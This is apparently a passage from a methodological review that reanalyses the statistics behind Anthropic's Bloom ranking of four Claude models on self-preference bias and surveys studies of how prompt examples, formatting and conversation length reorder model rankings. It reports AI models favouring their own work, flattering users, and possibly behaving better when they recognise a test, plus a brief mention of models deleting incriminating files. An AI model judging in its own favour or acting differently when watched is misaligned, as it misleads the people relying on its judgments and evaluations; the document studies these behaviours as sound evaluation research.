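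In its announcement of Bloom, Anthropic called the rankings "largely consistent" and said that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four whichever of these options the researcher chose. The published statistics support the claim about Sonnet 4.5 much better than the claim about the ranking as a whole.

### What the models had to do

In a typical scenario, the target model saw several poems, code snippets or interviews, one of them marked as its own work, and had to pick the best. The evaluator was given the target's name, which it needed to label that option correctly. For their main comparison, Gupta and colleagues ran three suites of 50 rollouts per model, with four seed examples that showed Sonnet 4 favouring itself. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the four ranked models, was the evaluator in at least the tests of seed examples, so it also wrote and scored those tests.

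Any choice of the target's own option counted as self-preference, whatever reason the target gave. An unbiased model choosing among three equally good options would still pick its own a third of the time, so a rate well above zero isn't in itself a sign of bias.

They also didn't control the order of the options or shuffle the labels, because they assumed any effect would be equal across experiments. The evaluator may lay out the options similarly in every experiment, but models can differ in how they respond to the layout. If the evaluator tends to list the target's option first, a model that tends to pick the first option will look more self-preferring than one that doesn't. This could affect the ranking, possibly in the same way under every setting.

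### The three results

The table gives the published values of Kendall's W and their p-values. The last column is arithmetic from W.

| Option varied | Values | W | p-value | Average Spearman correlation between settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed examples | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Maximum turns | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Evaluator reasoning effort | four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

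Gupta and colleagues concluded that the rankings were "mostly robust" to changes in examples and conversation length, and more sensitive to the evaluator's reasoning effort. If the first and second models in a ranking of four swap places, and so do the third and fourth, the new ranking has a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the old one. The rankings they call mostly robust differed from one another by about that much on average.

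### What changed when the examples changed

Adding one seed example raised the measured rates, and further examples of the same type added little for any of the four models. Without examples, Opus 4.1 wrote scenarios in which the target had to detect a resemblance to itself before it could favour itself. For instance, the target might have to rank three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's, or three versions of a binary search program, one of which was in Claude's coding style. In the scenarios modelled on the examples, the target is told which option is its own.

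Going from no examples to one therefore changes the question, while going from one to four mostly adds more of the same. Four of the five settings in this series are nearly repeats of one another, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the ranking would survive a real change. W does not account for this. If the four settings with examples gave exactly the same order and the setting without examples reversed the top three models, W would be 0.74. That is higher than the published 0.66, even though the only substantial change would have reversed most of the ranking.

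The series also varied how many examples the evaluator got, but not which ones. All of them followed the pattern of an evaluation Anthropic had already run. Two researchers independently measuring self-preference would probably choose different examples, and the study does not show whether they would get the same ranking.

There is some evidence that the content of the examples matters. In a separate experiment on political bias, Gupta and colleagues gave the evaluator two example questions, one from each side of the political spectrum. The 100 questions it wrote became noticeably more charged, though their topics hardly changed. This happened even though Bloom's standard instructions tell the evaluator not to fixate on examples. Gupta and colleagues analysed only the questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ranking of models would have changed too.

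### What changed when the conversations got longer

The models tended to show self-preference less often in conversations longer than one turn. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a second turn lets the model back away from a biased first answer. Some models may do this more readily than others, which could easily affect a ranking.

The results differed slightly in their further tests on Sonnet 4, where rates levelled off after two turns. This may be because at least some of those tests used no seed examples.

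The turn counts of 1, 2, 5 and 10 are upper limits. In 45% of the runs with a 25-turn limit, the evaluator stopped early after prematurely judging that the behaviour had appeared. Many conversations under the ten-turn limit may therefore have been no longer than those under the five-turn limit, so the settings may be more alike than they look. Reporting the actual number of turns alongside the limit, or making the evaluator continue to the limit, would help show how length affects the ranking.

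### What changed when the evaluator reasoned more

Changing the evaluator's reasoning effort affected the ranking most. Gupta and colleagues report that Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 all shifted considerably, with Sonnet 4 shifting the most.

This result does not isolate the effect of the judge, because an evaluator that reasons more might apply the scoring scale more strictly, write subtler scenarios or press the target harder. A researcher could separate these explanations by saving one set of transcripts and having the same judge score them at each level of reasoning.

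Gupta and colleagues found that more reasoning by the target, Sonnet 4, generally reduced its self-preference, with the biggest drop between medium and high effort. As its reasoning increased, Sonnet 4 increasingly noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, rather than choosing the other options more evenly.

That result comes from only one model and may not generalise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) raised the reasoning effort of two proprietary models that were judging answers on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Self-preference didn't fall and may have risen slightly. If reasoning makes one model less biased and another more biased, their ranking depends on how much reasoning the researcher allows.

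### What the p-values test

The published p-values match the chi-squared approximation, which uses the statistic m(n − 1)W for m settings and n models. This is 5 × 3 × 0.66 = 9.9 for the seed examples, 4 × 3 × 0.63 = 7.56 for the turns and 4 × 3 × 0.38 = 4.56 for the evaluator's reasoning. With three degrees of freedom, the p-values are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.21. Counting all possible orders is more accurate with so few models, and gives about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24.

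A low p-value is evidence that the rankings aren't random, but it doesn't show that they are stable. Some relation between them is expected, because the four models and the behaviour are the same in every setting. A researcher who relies on the ranking wants to know how often two models swap places, which the p-value doesn't measure.

A high p-value isn't evidence that the ranking changed, either. With four models and four settings, W has to reach 0.65 before the shortcut gives a p-value below 0.05, so rankings that agree moderately well will often fall short. The data for reasoning effort, with a p-value of 0.21, are compatible with both random orders and a fair amount of agreement.

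The p-values also depend on the number of settings. The results for examples and turns fall on opposite sides of the conventional 0.05 threshold, but most of the difference between their p-values comes from the fifth setting. With five settings, a W of 0.63 would have given a p-value of 0.02, the same as the published figure for the examples.

It is also unclear whether reasoning effort disturbs the ranking more than conversation length does. The gap between 0.63 and 0.38 is 0.25, which is also the standard deviation of the difference in W between two batches of four random orders. Real rankings aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but the gap is weak evidence that one option matters more than the other.

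### One model in last place is enough for 0.60

W can be high because the whole order is stable, or because one model always comes last. With only four models, a consistent last place is enough to raise W much of the way to its maximum.

Suppose that one of four models comes last in all m settings, and the other three swap places so evenly that none does better than another overall. The last model's ranks add up to 4m. The other three share ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each has a total of 2m. The mean of the four totals is 2.5m. The last model is 1.5m above it and each of the others 0.5m below, so the sum of squares is

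S = 2.25m² + 3 × 0.25m² = 3m²

With four models, W = S/(5m²), which gives 3/5 = 0.60. More generally, if W₃ is the agreement among the other three models alone,

W = 0.60 + 0.40 × W₃

The published values, 0.66 for examples and 0.63 for turns, are barely above this floor. They are also slightly below the average W expected if Sonnet 4.5 always came last and the other three models were in random order. That average would be 0.68 for the examples and 0.70 for the turns, because random orders of three models give an average W₃ of 0.20 for five settings and 0.25 for four.

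The rank totals below are calculated from the published figures and assume no ties. If Sonnet 4.5 was last in every setting of the two series, according to the chart's caption, only one set of totals fits each value of W.

| Series | Total for Sonnet 4.5 | Totals for the other three | Agreement among the other three (W₃) | Chance of at least this much agreement from random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
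| Seed examples (5 settings) | 20 | 8, 10, 12 | 0.16 | 52% |
| Maximum turns (4 settings) | 16 | 7, 8, 9 | 0.06 | 93% |

On this reading, the data show no sign of a stable order among Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Even the significant result for the seed examples is not evidence of one, because any model that comes last in all five settings guarantees a W of at least 0.60, and therefore a p-value of 0.03 or less, however the other three are ranked.

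The evidence for last place is comparatively strong. If the orders were random, the chance of the same model coming last in every setting would be 1 in 256 for five settings and 1 in 64 for four. The rankings therefore show fairly clearly which of these four models has the least self-preference on this kind of test, but they provide almost no basis for choosing between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

The calculation depends on Sonnet 4.5 having been last throughout. If it wasn't, the totals could also be 8, 8, 16 and 18, which give the same W of 0.66 for the examples. Those totals would suggest a stable split into two pairs of models, with a lot of movement within the pairs.

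Weak agreement among the three remaining models could come from sampling noise alone, which lowers W even when the settings affect every model equally. If each rate comes from 150 rollouts, as in the main comparison, and two models have true rates near 50% that are three points apart in every setting, the standard error of the gap is 5.8 points, so the measured order would be wrong in about 30% of settings. Because W uses only the ranks and ignores the size of the gaps, it can't distinguish models with nearly equal rates, whose order often changes by chance, from models that respond differently to the setting. The remark that Sonnet 4 was particularly sensitive to the evaluator's reasoning does suggest more than noise, but one of three noisy models will always appear to have moved the most.

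### The reasoning result doesn't fit the caption

By the same arithmetic, the third value of W conflicts with what Gupta and colleagues write about Sonnet 4.5. They write in the caption that it has the lowest rate across all configurations, in the main text that it has the lowest rate across "nearly all" of them, and in their discussion of the reasoning test that it "remained the least biased".

Sonnet 4.5 did not have the lowest rate on at least one of the four levels of evaluator reasoning, and possibly more. If it had been lowest at all four, W would be at least 0.60, but the published value is 0.38. With four settings and no ties, a model's rank total can be at most 14 when W is 0.38, and a model that is always last has a total of 16. A model could reach 14 by being last at three levels and second at the fourth, or last at two and third at the other two.

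The conflict could be due to ties, if Sonnet 4.5 shared the lowest rate with another model at several levels. The W might also come from average scores, while the caption describes elicitation rates, or one of the figures may be wrong. The simplest explanation is that "nearly all" is right and the caption overstates the result. If the exceptions are all in the reasoning series, the calculations for examples and turns still hold. The rates for each model at each level would show which explanation is right. Gupta and colleagues have published the seed files, so another team could rerun the experiments, although new scenarios would give somewhat different rates.

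### Agreement with the system card

Gupta and colleagues had another reason to trust the ranking, because an earlier evaluation had also produced it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a test of self-preference on the same four models. In one version, a model chose its favourite among poems attributed to different AI models. The testers tried many arrangements of poems and names, and ran control prompts in which code names hid which poem was attributed to the model itself. They measured how much more often a model chose a poem when the prompt openly attributed it to that model.

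This design avoids two weaknesses of the Bloom version. A model that picks the first poem out of habit does so with and without the code names, so the habit cancels out. And a model without any bias scores zero, instead of a third or a quarter. Bloom's cruder measure still gave the same order, which is somewhat reassuring, since a random ranking would have only a 1 in 24 chance of fully matching the earlier one. However, the Bloom report calls the two rankings the same only in a caption, and its text calls them similar.

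The agreement is also narrower than it sounds, because the seed examples copied the format of the system card's test, and two such similar tests should give similar results.

The card's own results show that the ranking can change with the question. In a second version of the test, Anthropic gave each model a set of benchmark scores and asked which AI model was best. Sonnet 4 was much more likely to choose itself when it knew which scores were its own, and Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more likely to. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were biased against themselves. Sonnet 4.5 therefore favours itself least of the four models on poems but second most on benchmark scores, behind Sonnet 4.

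A researcher could defend either version as a measure of self-preference. Yet Sonnet 4.5, which has the most secure position in Bloom's ranking, loses it when the task changes from judging poems to reading scores. The thirteen settings did not test such a change, since nearly all of them kept the format of the poem task. That change in rank is a stronger reason to doubt that Sonnet 4.5 is the least self-preferring model in general than any of the three values of W.

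### Whether Sonnet 4.5 noticed the test

A model can also hold the same rank under many settings because the same flaw in the test affects it every time. Across Bloom's four main benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues found recurring signs that a model recognised it was being evaluated in only four of 16 models. Sonnet 4.5 is the only one of those four that also appears in the self-preference case study. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, it could rank as the least biased model in that study without being less biased than the others in ordinary use.

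They looked at this in 150 two-turn rollouts with Sonnet 4.5. Self-preference scores were lower in conversations where the model showed more awareness of the evaluation, and in those that the judge found unrealistic or invalid as a test. When they removed the conversations that scored 7 or more on these flaws, the rate of self-preference rose slightly, so openly expressed awareness seems to explain only a small part of Sonnet 4.5's low rate.

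A model might recognise a test without saying so, and filtering transcripts can't catch that. Anthropic tried to investigate this unspoken awareness by suppressing the patterns in Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that appeared to represent it. Misbehaviour increased in some tests, but was still no more common than in Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4. The experiments covered other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting incriminating files, rather than self-preference. They make it less likely that Sonnet 4.5 came last only because it recognised the test, but they don't rule that out.

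### Newer models

All four models in the case study are from 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations since. Other researchers have used parts of Bloom on more recent systems. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, used Bloom's understanding and ideation stages to help write scenarios for 24 models from nine providers, but ran the conversations with its own software, so its results can't serve as a repeat of the thirteen settings.

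Anthropic has continued to test its models for self-preference, using a different method. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the newer test has a model rate transcripts and checks whether the ratings rise when the model is told that Claude wrote them. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism and Sonnet 4.6 somewhat less. For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which gives little basis for ranking one below the other.

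The closest thing to a new version of Bloom's test of conversation length is a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). It had eight models each play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash, and two Qwen models. Each consultation ran for eight turns, counting the doctor's and the patient's turns separately, and the researchers made shorter versions by cutting it off after two, four and six turns. All eight models then ranked the consultations at each length, without knowing which model had played the doctor.

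The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank a model gives a consultation it took part in with the average rank the other seven judges give it. A bias of +1 means the model places its own work one position higher than the others do. Averaged over all eight models, the bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 at every length, and the differences between lengths weren't significant (p = 0.17).

That test concerns only the average. The models' order, worked out from the published biases, was the same at four, six and eight turns: Sol, Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 5, Qwen 3.5, Sonnet 5, Qwen 3.8. At two turns, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, Sol fourth and the two Claude models last, and Kendall's tau between this order and the later one is only 0.43. Over all four lengths, W is 0.875, far above Bloom's 0.63.

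Here, too, part of the agreement comes from a fixed split between model families. The GPT and Gemini models took the top four places at every length, and the Claude and Qwen models took the bottom four. That split alone would give a W of 0.76, even if the models within each group had no consistent order. Unlike in the Bloom study, however, the order within the groups also seems somewhat consistent.

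The ranking would probably look less stable with fresh conversations at each length. The shorter consultations are the opening parts of the longer ones, so a lucky or unlucky conversation affects several lengths at once. Some neighbouring models are also almost level. At four turns, Sol's bias is 0.73 and Terra's is 0.72, while the one interval that Ansari and colleagues give for a single model at a single length extends 0.17 to either side. The three identical orders therefore probably don't show that every position is secure.

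Bloom and the medical study also measure different kinds of self-preference. In Bloom, the evaluator writes the options and attributes one to the target, which may then favour it because of the label. In the medical study, the models favoured work they had produced themselves, which was not labelled as theirs. A ranking on one is therefore weak evidence of the ranking on the other.

Ansari and colleagues report a second measure from the same judgments, the Own-Answer Win Rate, which is the share of competing consultations that a model ranks below its own. W across the four lengths is 0.57 by this measure, compared with 0.875 by the first. Opus 5 rises from seventh place at two turns to first at eight, while Qwen 3.5 drops from first to seventh. A model's win rate can rise because its consultations are better as well as because it is biased towards them, and the longer consultations differed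 greatly in quality. By the judges' combined ranking, Qwen 3.5 had the best consultations at two turns and the worst at eight.

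## Examples in the tested model's prompt

Prompt examples are solved cases in the tested model's prompt. Gupta and colleagues varied the seed examples instead. The clearest recent test of how prompt examples affect a ranking comes from medicine, and it measures accuracy rather than behaviour.

### LiveClin with no, one and three examples

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 1,407 patient cases from recent medical journals. Each case opens with a short scenario, followed by three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The model receives new findings as the case proceeds and sees its own earlier answers. A case counts as correct only if the model answers every question correctly.

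The main results use no examples (zero-shot). To check whether this disadvantaged some models, Wang and colleagues reran all their models with one and then three solved examples from the same medical field as the question. They published the scores of nine models.

| Model | No examples | One example | Three examples | Change, none to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 35.8% | 35.1% | −0.4 |
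| InternVL 3.5-241B | 34.4% | 34.7% | 34.9% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 33.1% | 32.9% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.8% | 31.5% | 32.3% | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3% | 27.0% | 27.9% | +0.6 |
| LingShu-32B | 20.1% | 18.4% | 18.0% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 17.2% | 17.4% | 17.0% | −0.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 15.6% | 14.6% | 13.5% | −2.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 9.2% | 8.0% | 5.7% | −3.5 |

All three columns rank the nine models in the same order, so Kendall's tau is 1 between any two columns. But the scores of LingShu, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT, the three models trained specially for medicine, fell by between 2.1 and 3.5 points with three examples, while none of the six general models' scores changed by more than 0.8. When Wang and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test under identical conditions, the three medical models' scores varied by at most 0.1 points, so randomness in their answers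 can't explain the falls.

Tau is perfect partly because of which models the table includes. MedGemma fell from 15.6% to 13.5%, which put it below the zero-shot scores of four models that aren't shown, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. LingShu and HuatuoGPT each moved past two more. If those eight models scored the same with three examples as with none, and no other pair changed order, 8 of the 325 pairs among the 26 models would reverse and tau would be about 0.95. That is still very high, but someone choosing between MedGemma and GPT-4o mini would get a different answer. The table also omits o3, which had the best zero-shot score (35.7%), so we can't tell from it whether the top model would stay first.

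The Qwen row also conflicts with the repeated zero-shot runs, in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 18.6% and the 17.2% came from the smaller 32B version. If 18.6% is right and the larger model reacted to examples as little as the row suggests, it would overtake LingShu with one example and stay ahead with three. Tau between the zero-shot ranking and either the one-example or three-example ranking would then be 0.94.

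The three identical orders are weaker evidence for the ranking at the top than they appear to be. GPT-5 led InternVL by only 1.1 points without examples and 0.2 points with three, and a score near 35% on 1,407 cases has a standard error of 1.3 points. Every run also used the same cases, so a selection that happened to favour one model would have helped it each time.

Wang and colleagues think the medical models probably fell because the examples made the prompt longer than the texts they were mainly trained on. Two of their results fit this. All three models did worse with three examples than with one, and the open medical models tended to make their mistakes in the last quarter of a case, when the conversation is longest. But specialised training might also have made these models worse at using examples. Replacing the examples with irrelevant text of the same length would help separate the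 two explanations.

### How examples can reorder models

Besides adding length, examples affect a score by showing the model what an answer should look like. Suppose model A gets 80% of the questions right but puts its answer in the required format only 85% of the time. A marking program that rejects any other format gives it 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. Model B gets only 74% right but follows the format 98% of the time, so it scores 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73 and ranks first. If a few examples in the prompt lead both models to follow the format 99% of the time, A scores 0.79 and B still scores 0.73, so the ranking reverses.

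A gained 11 points because the program could now read its answers. Neither model learned anything about the subject. Which ranking is better depends on how the model will be used. A company whose software needs answers in a fixed format, and which won't supply examples, should prefer B, but A is better if a person will read the answers.

Wang and colleagues used a fairly lenient marking program. It looks for an answer in a marked box, then for a phrase such as "the correct answer is", and finally for a single letter at the end. This left few formatting failures for the examples to fix, which may be why the general models' results hardly changed.

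Examples can also pull a model towards the answers they contain. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. In an extreme case, they put the test question itself in the prompt as an example with a wrong answer, and no model, whatever its size, could overcome the wrong answer.

They also tried a subtler version, in which the correct answer to all five examples had the same letter. For one model from each of four families, they report drops of 12 to 28 points. However, they appear to have compared scores on three difficult subjects with a baseline for all 57. Measured from the baseline for the same three subjects, the 16 changes range from −11 to +2 points, and all but two are smaller than five points. The largest drop was Llama-2-7b's, when every example had the answer A. The same-letter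 examples do affect at least some models, but by much less than the reported 12 to 28 points.

### Older studies of order, format and wording

Studies of much older models first raised the worry that prompts can decide rankings. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) changed only the order of four examples, which can be arranged in 24 ways. When the same model classified film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy was over 85% with some orders and about 50%, no better than guessing, with others. With most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often.

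The results of Lu and colleagues imply that rankings can reverse, though the study didn't compare rankings of models. With one order of examples, the largest GPT-2 model scored 88.7% and the next largest 51.6%. But averaged over many orders and five sets of examples, the smaller model led on film reviews, by 74.5% to 66.8%. Across the 24 orders, the scores of two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05, so how well an order suits one model is almost no guide to how well it suits another. Larger models' scores varied less on some tasks but not all. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of choosing examples from that of ordering them, and reports that order still matters and that an order that works well everywhere is hard to find.

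In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the examples and their order fixed and varied only the layout, such as capital letters, colons and line breaks. Across 53 tasks with ten layouts each, the median gap between a model's scores on its best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. Increasing the number of examples from one to five didn't remove the gap.

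Sclar and colleagues also measured how often a change of layout reverses the ranking of two models. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under another layout about 14% of the time. The figure was the same for Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B. With 1,000 questions per comparison, they could test whether these reversals were due to chance. Both the original and the reversed lead were significant in 76% of reversals between the two larger models and 47% of those between the two smaller ones, so many of the reversals were real effects of the layout.

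Mizrahi and colleagues changed the wording of the instruction. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. For each task, they calculated Kendall's W, which measures how closely the model rankings agreed across all the wordings. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.91. On simple language tasks, with no example in the prompt, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, where every prompt included an example of the answer format, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. Showing the format may have made the rankings more stable, but the tasks and the number of models also differed.

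In 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of wordings gave rankings with a negative tau, meaning that most pairs of models changed order. This exaggerates the typical disagreement, because about 200 wordings per task make some 20,000 pairs, and the result reflects only the most extreme one. Each score also came from only 100 questions, so some of the disagreement is chance.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that some small changes matter much more than others. They compared each altered MMLU test with the original, and the table gives tau between the two rankings. (Their text defines the measure as (τ + 1)/2, but the printed values match ordinary tau when one recalculates them from the scores.)

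| Change to the test | Tau with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Rare symbols in place of A, B, C and D | 0.64 |
| Scoring each answer's text without showing the other options | 0.53 |
| Correct answer always in position A | 0.46 |
| Five trivial questions added as examples | 0.89 to 0.93 |

They concluded that minor changes to the examples have little effect on rankings. Their baseline scores support this for MMLU, where going from no examples to five gives a tau of 0.93. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same change gives a tau of only 0.75, and Llama-2-70b replaces Yi-34B in first place. The examples helped the Llama 2 models most, raising their scores by 7 to 10 points, compared with 3 to 6 for the other models. The models didn't see the answer options in the ARC test, so the examples may have taught them more about the kind of answer expected.

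### How much comes from rigid marking

In a later reply, *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this instability to how answers are scored. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and first scored the answers by the usual automatic methods. For multiple-choice tests, these methods use the probability the model gives to each option. For open answers, a program compares the text with the correct answer by fixed rules. They then scored the answers again with a judge model, which saw the correct answer and decided whether the tested model's answer matched it.

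Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual method, but stayed close to 90% with the judge. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates.

| Benchmark | Usual method, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
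| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Better scoring clearly helps, even with two older models, so the improvement isn't only due to newer models handling prompts better. The scoring method could also explain much of the earlier results, because Sclar and colleagues mostly scored answers by the probability of each option.

The four-model column is the fairer comparison, because adding three proprietary models makes a high correlation easier to get. If those three always ranked above the four open ones, the average correlation would be 0.75 even with a random order inside each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rankings of the four open models still agree only moderately across templates. These models are all small and may have similar scores on such a hard test, in which case small changes could reorder them.

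Human markers confirmed that some of the sensitivity to templates comes from the models. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong across templates on only 52% of the questions. The models always chose their most probable next word, so random sampling can't account for this. A model can keep nearly the same average score while changing many of its individual answers.

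The results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, are the most relevant here because the templates also used different solved examples. The average correlation between rankings was 0.96 with either marking method. The rule-based program for MATH recognises different ways of writing the same expression, so format caused few marking errors. With good marking and seven models that differ a lot in ability, changing the examples had almost no effect on the ranking.

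### What carries over to behaviour

All these studies measure accuracy, so their tau and W values are poor estimates of how much a behavioural ranking depends on the prompt.

Two of Mizrahi and colleagues' tasks come close to measuring behaviour. W was 0.89 for a short version of BBQ, a test of social bias, and 0.32 for "known unknowns", which tests whether a model admits that a question has no known answer. Rankings were therefore much more stable on the first task than on the second. Both figures are based on ranking models by accuracy, not by how often they show a particular behaviour.

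The formatting problem mostly disappears when a judge reads a free conversation, as in Bloom. It remains in tests that make the model pick an option, such as questionnaires about values, where it can hide the behaviour being tested. For example, Sonnet 4 declined to judge its own entry, which was a meaningful response to a conflict of interest. A strict marking program would treat that as a missing answer, and examples in which somebody always picks an option might stop the model from declining.

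The pull towards the examples' answers is likely to matter more for behaviour than for accuracy. In a mathematics test, an example demonstrates a method. In a test of flattery, an example of an honest reply is close to an instruction not to flatter. If models differ in how readily they copy, the examples can change the ranking. As a simple model, suppose that a model copies the examples in a share s of its replies and otherwise behaves as usual, with a flattery rate of b. If a share e of the examples contain flattery, its new rate is

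rate = (1 − s) × b + s × e

The invented figures below apply this to a model C that copies readily and a model D that doesn't.

| Model | No examples | Only honest examples | Only flattering examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (s = 0.7) | 30% | 9% | 79% |
| D (s = 0.3) | 20% | 14% | 44% |

Model C flatters more than model D when the prompt contains flattering examples or none, but less than D when it contains honest examples. The ranking therefore depends on the content of the examples as well as their number. A researcher who tested only zero, one and three honest examples would miss the effect of content.

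Hua and colleagues' reassuring result only partly applies to evaluations of behaviours such as flattery. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. A judge of flattery has no correct answer to compare against, so using one removes the formatting problem but adds a new source of disagreement.

LiveClin's stable order is also weak evidence that behavioural rankings hold when scores are close. Its nine published models range from 9% to 36%, and most gaps between neighbouring models are larger than the changes the examples caused. Shifts as large as those in the medical models could reorder frontier models that are two or three points apart on a behaviour.

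Most conversational tests don't put solved examples in the tested model's prompt, but a long conversation may have a similar effect because the model's earlier replies stay in the prompt. If a model flatters the user in its first reply, its prompt for the second reply contains an example of flattery.

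## Short and long conversations

A ranking based on short conversations might not hold in long ones if a model's early replies shape its later ones, because differences between models could then grow as the conversation goes on. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models on short and long conversations and found no significant difference for any of them. But their test was too small to rule out an effect that would change the ranking.

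### A null result from 38 long conversations

AttuneBench tests emotional intelligence. Eleven people held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money and family, and recorded for each turn how they felt, what the chatbot had done and which reply they preferred. Each tested model then read the conversations turn by turn and tried to predict what the people had recorded. A composite score from 0 to 100 summarises how well it did.

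The conversations had 5 to 11 turns. Lubrano and colleagues compared each model's composite score on the 162 conversations of up to six turns with its score on the 38 longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did 1.2 points better on the long ones and Mistral Large 1.3 points worse, with the other models in between. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that the order of the models holds across lengths, but warn that 38 long conversations provide little statistical power.

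That warning deserves more weight than the conclusion. The reported effect sizes imply a standard error of at least one point for a difference of 1.3 points. After correction for 11 tests, a true difference of two points would have had at most about a one in five chance of being significant. But the best and worst models are only 4.2 points apart, so a two-point change could move a model halfway down the ranking.

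The test also evaluates each model separately, whereas a ranking depends on the gaps between models. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large was 2.5 points wider in the long conversations. Since every model was given the same conversations, a better test would compare the paired gap between two models in short conversations with the gap in long ones. Pairing would remove much of the noise, because every model scored 8 to 14 points lower on the harder half of the conversations than on the easier half.

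Even a larger study of this kind would provide little evidence about behaviour that builds up over a conversation. The tested models hadn't written the earlier replies, so the study couldn't detect whether a model grows more flattering as it goes along. The participants also decided when to stop, so the long conversations may differ from the short ones in mood or subject.

Lubrano and colleagues found that models became less accurate at identifying what the chatbot had done as a conversation went on. Their average accuracy fell from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last. Accuracy fell for nine of the 11 models, but not for Qwen 2.5 72B or Opus 4.7. The average drop is about as large as the gap between the best and worst models on this measure, so a model that doesn't decline could gain several places by the end. However, the differences across thirds for individual models weren't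 statistically significant after correction, so it isn't clear which models decline most.

This decline is compatible with finding no effect of length. Short and long conversations both have a beginning and an end, so a score averaged over the whole conversation includes the decline in both.

### The same task in one turn or several

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a much larger effect when they gave models the same task in one turn or several. They tested capability, using about 100 tasks from each of six areas, including Python code, database queries and school mathematics, and split each instruction into pieces. The model either gets the whole instruction at once or talks to a simulated user who reveals at most one piece per turn. For example, the user might first ask how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later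 mention how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt.

The researchers tested 15 models, with ten runs per task in each format. Scores were 39% lower on average in the multi-turn format. Models kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The amount of text also explains little of it, since most of the tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

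The overall order of the models mostly held. For the 13 models that did all six tasks, Kendall's tau between the single-turn and multi-turn averages, calculated from the published scores, is 0.82, and 7 of the 78 pairs of models switched order. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to third, behind GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The order on a single task can change much more. When the models had to write commands for other software, tau was only 0.28. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3 and from third place to twelfth, while Command A fell from 98.5 to 72.0 and stayed first. Nine of the 13 models scored between 94 and 99 in a single turn, which is too close for their order to mean much. In the multi-turn version, the same nine were spread over 39 points. Many of the reversals therefore changed an order that was largely due to chance, and the single-turn test was too easy to show the large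 differences between the models.

Splitting the task also made the scores noisier. For a given task, the gap between a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores more than doubled on average. When Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into between one and eight pieces, this gap for GPT-4o was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. A ranking based on multi-turn conversations may therefore need more rollouts than a single-turn ranking to be equally reliable.

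The problem is somewhat smaller in newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a retest by Laban's team found a drop of 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training on a model's own single-turn behaviour can largely remove this kind of failure. If only some developers train for it, their models could rise in multi-turn rankings while the single-turn order stays the same. *TurnWise* (2026) offers a way to measure this by comparing a model's reply in a conversation with its own reply to an equivalent single prompt.

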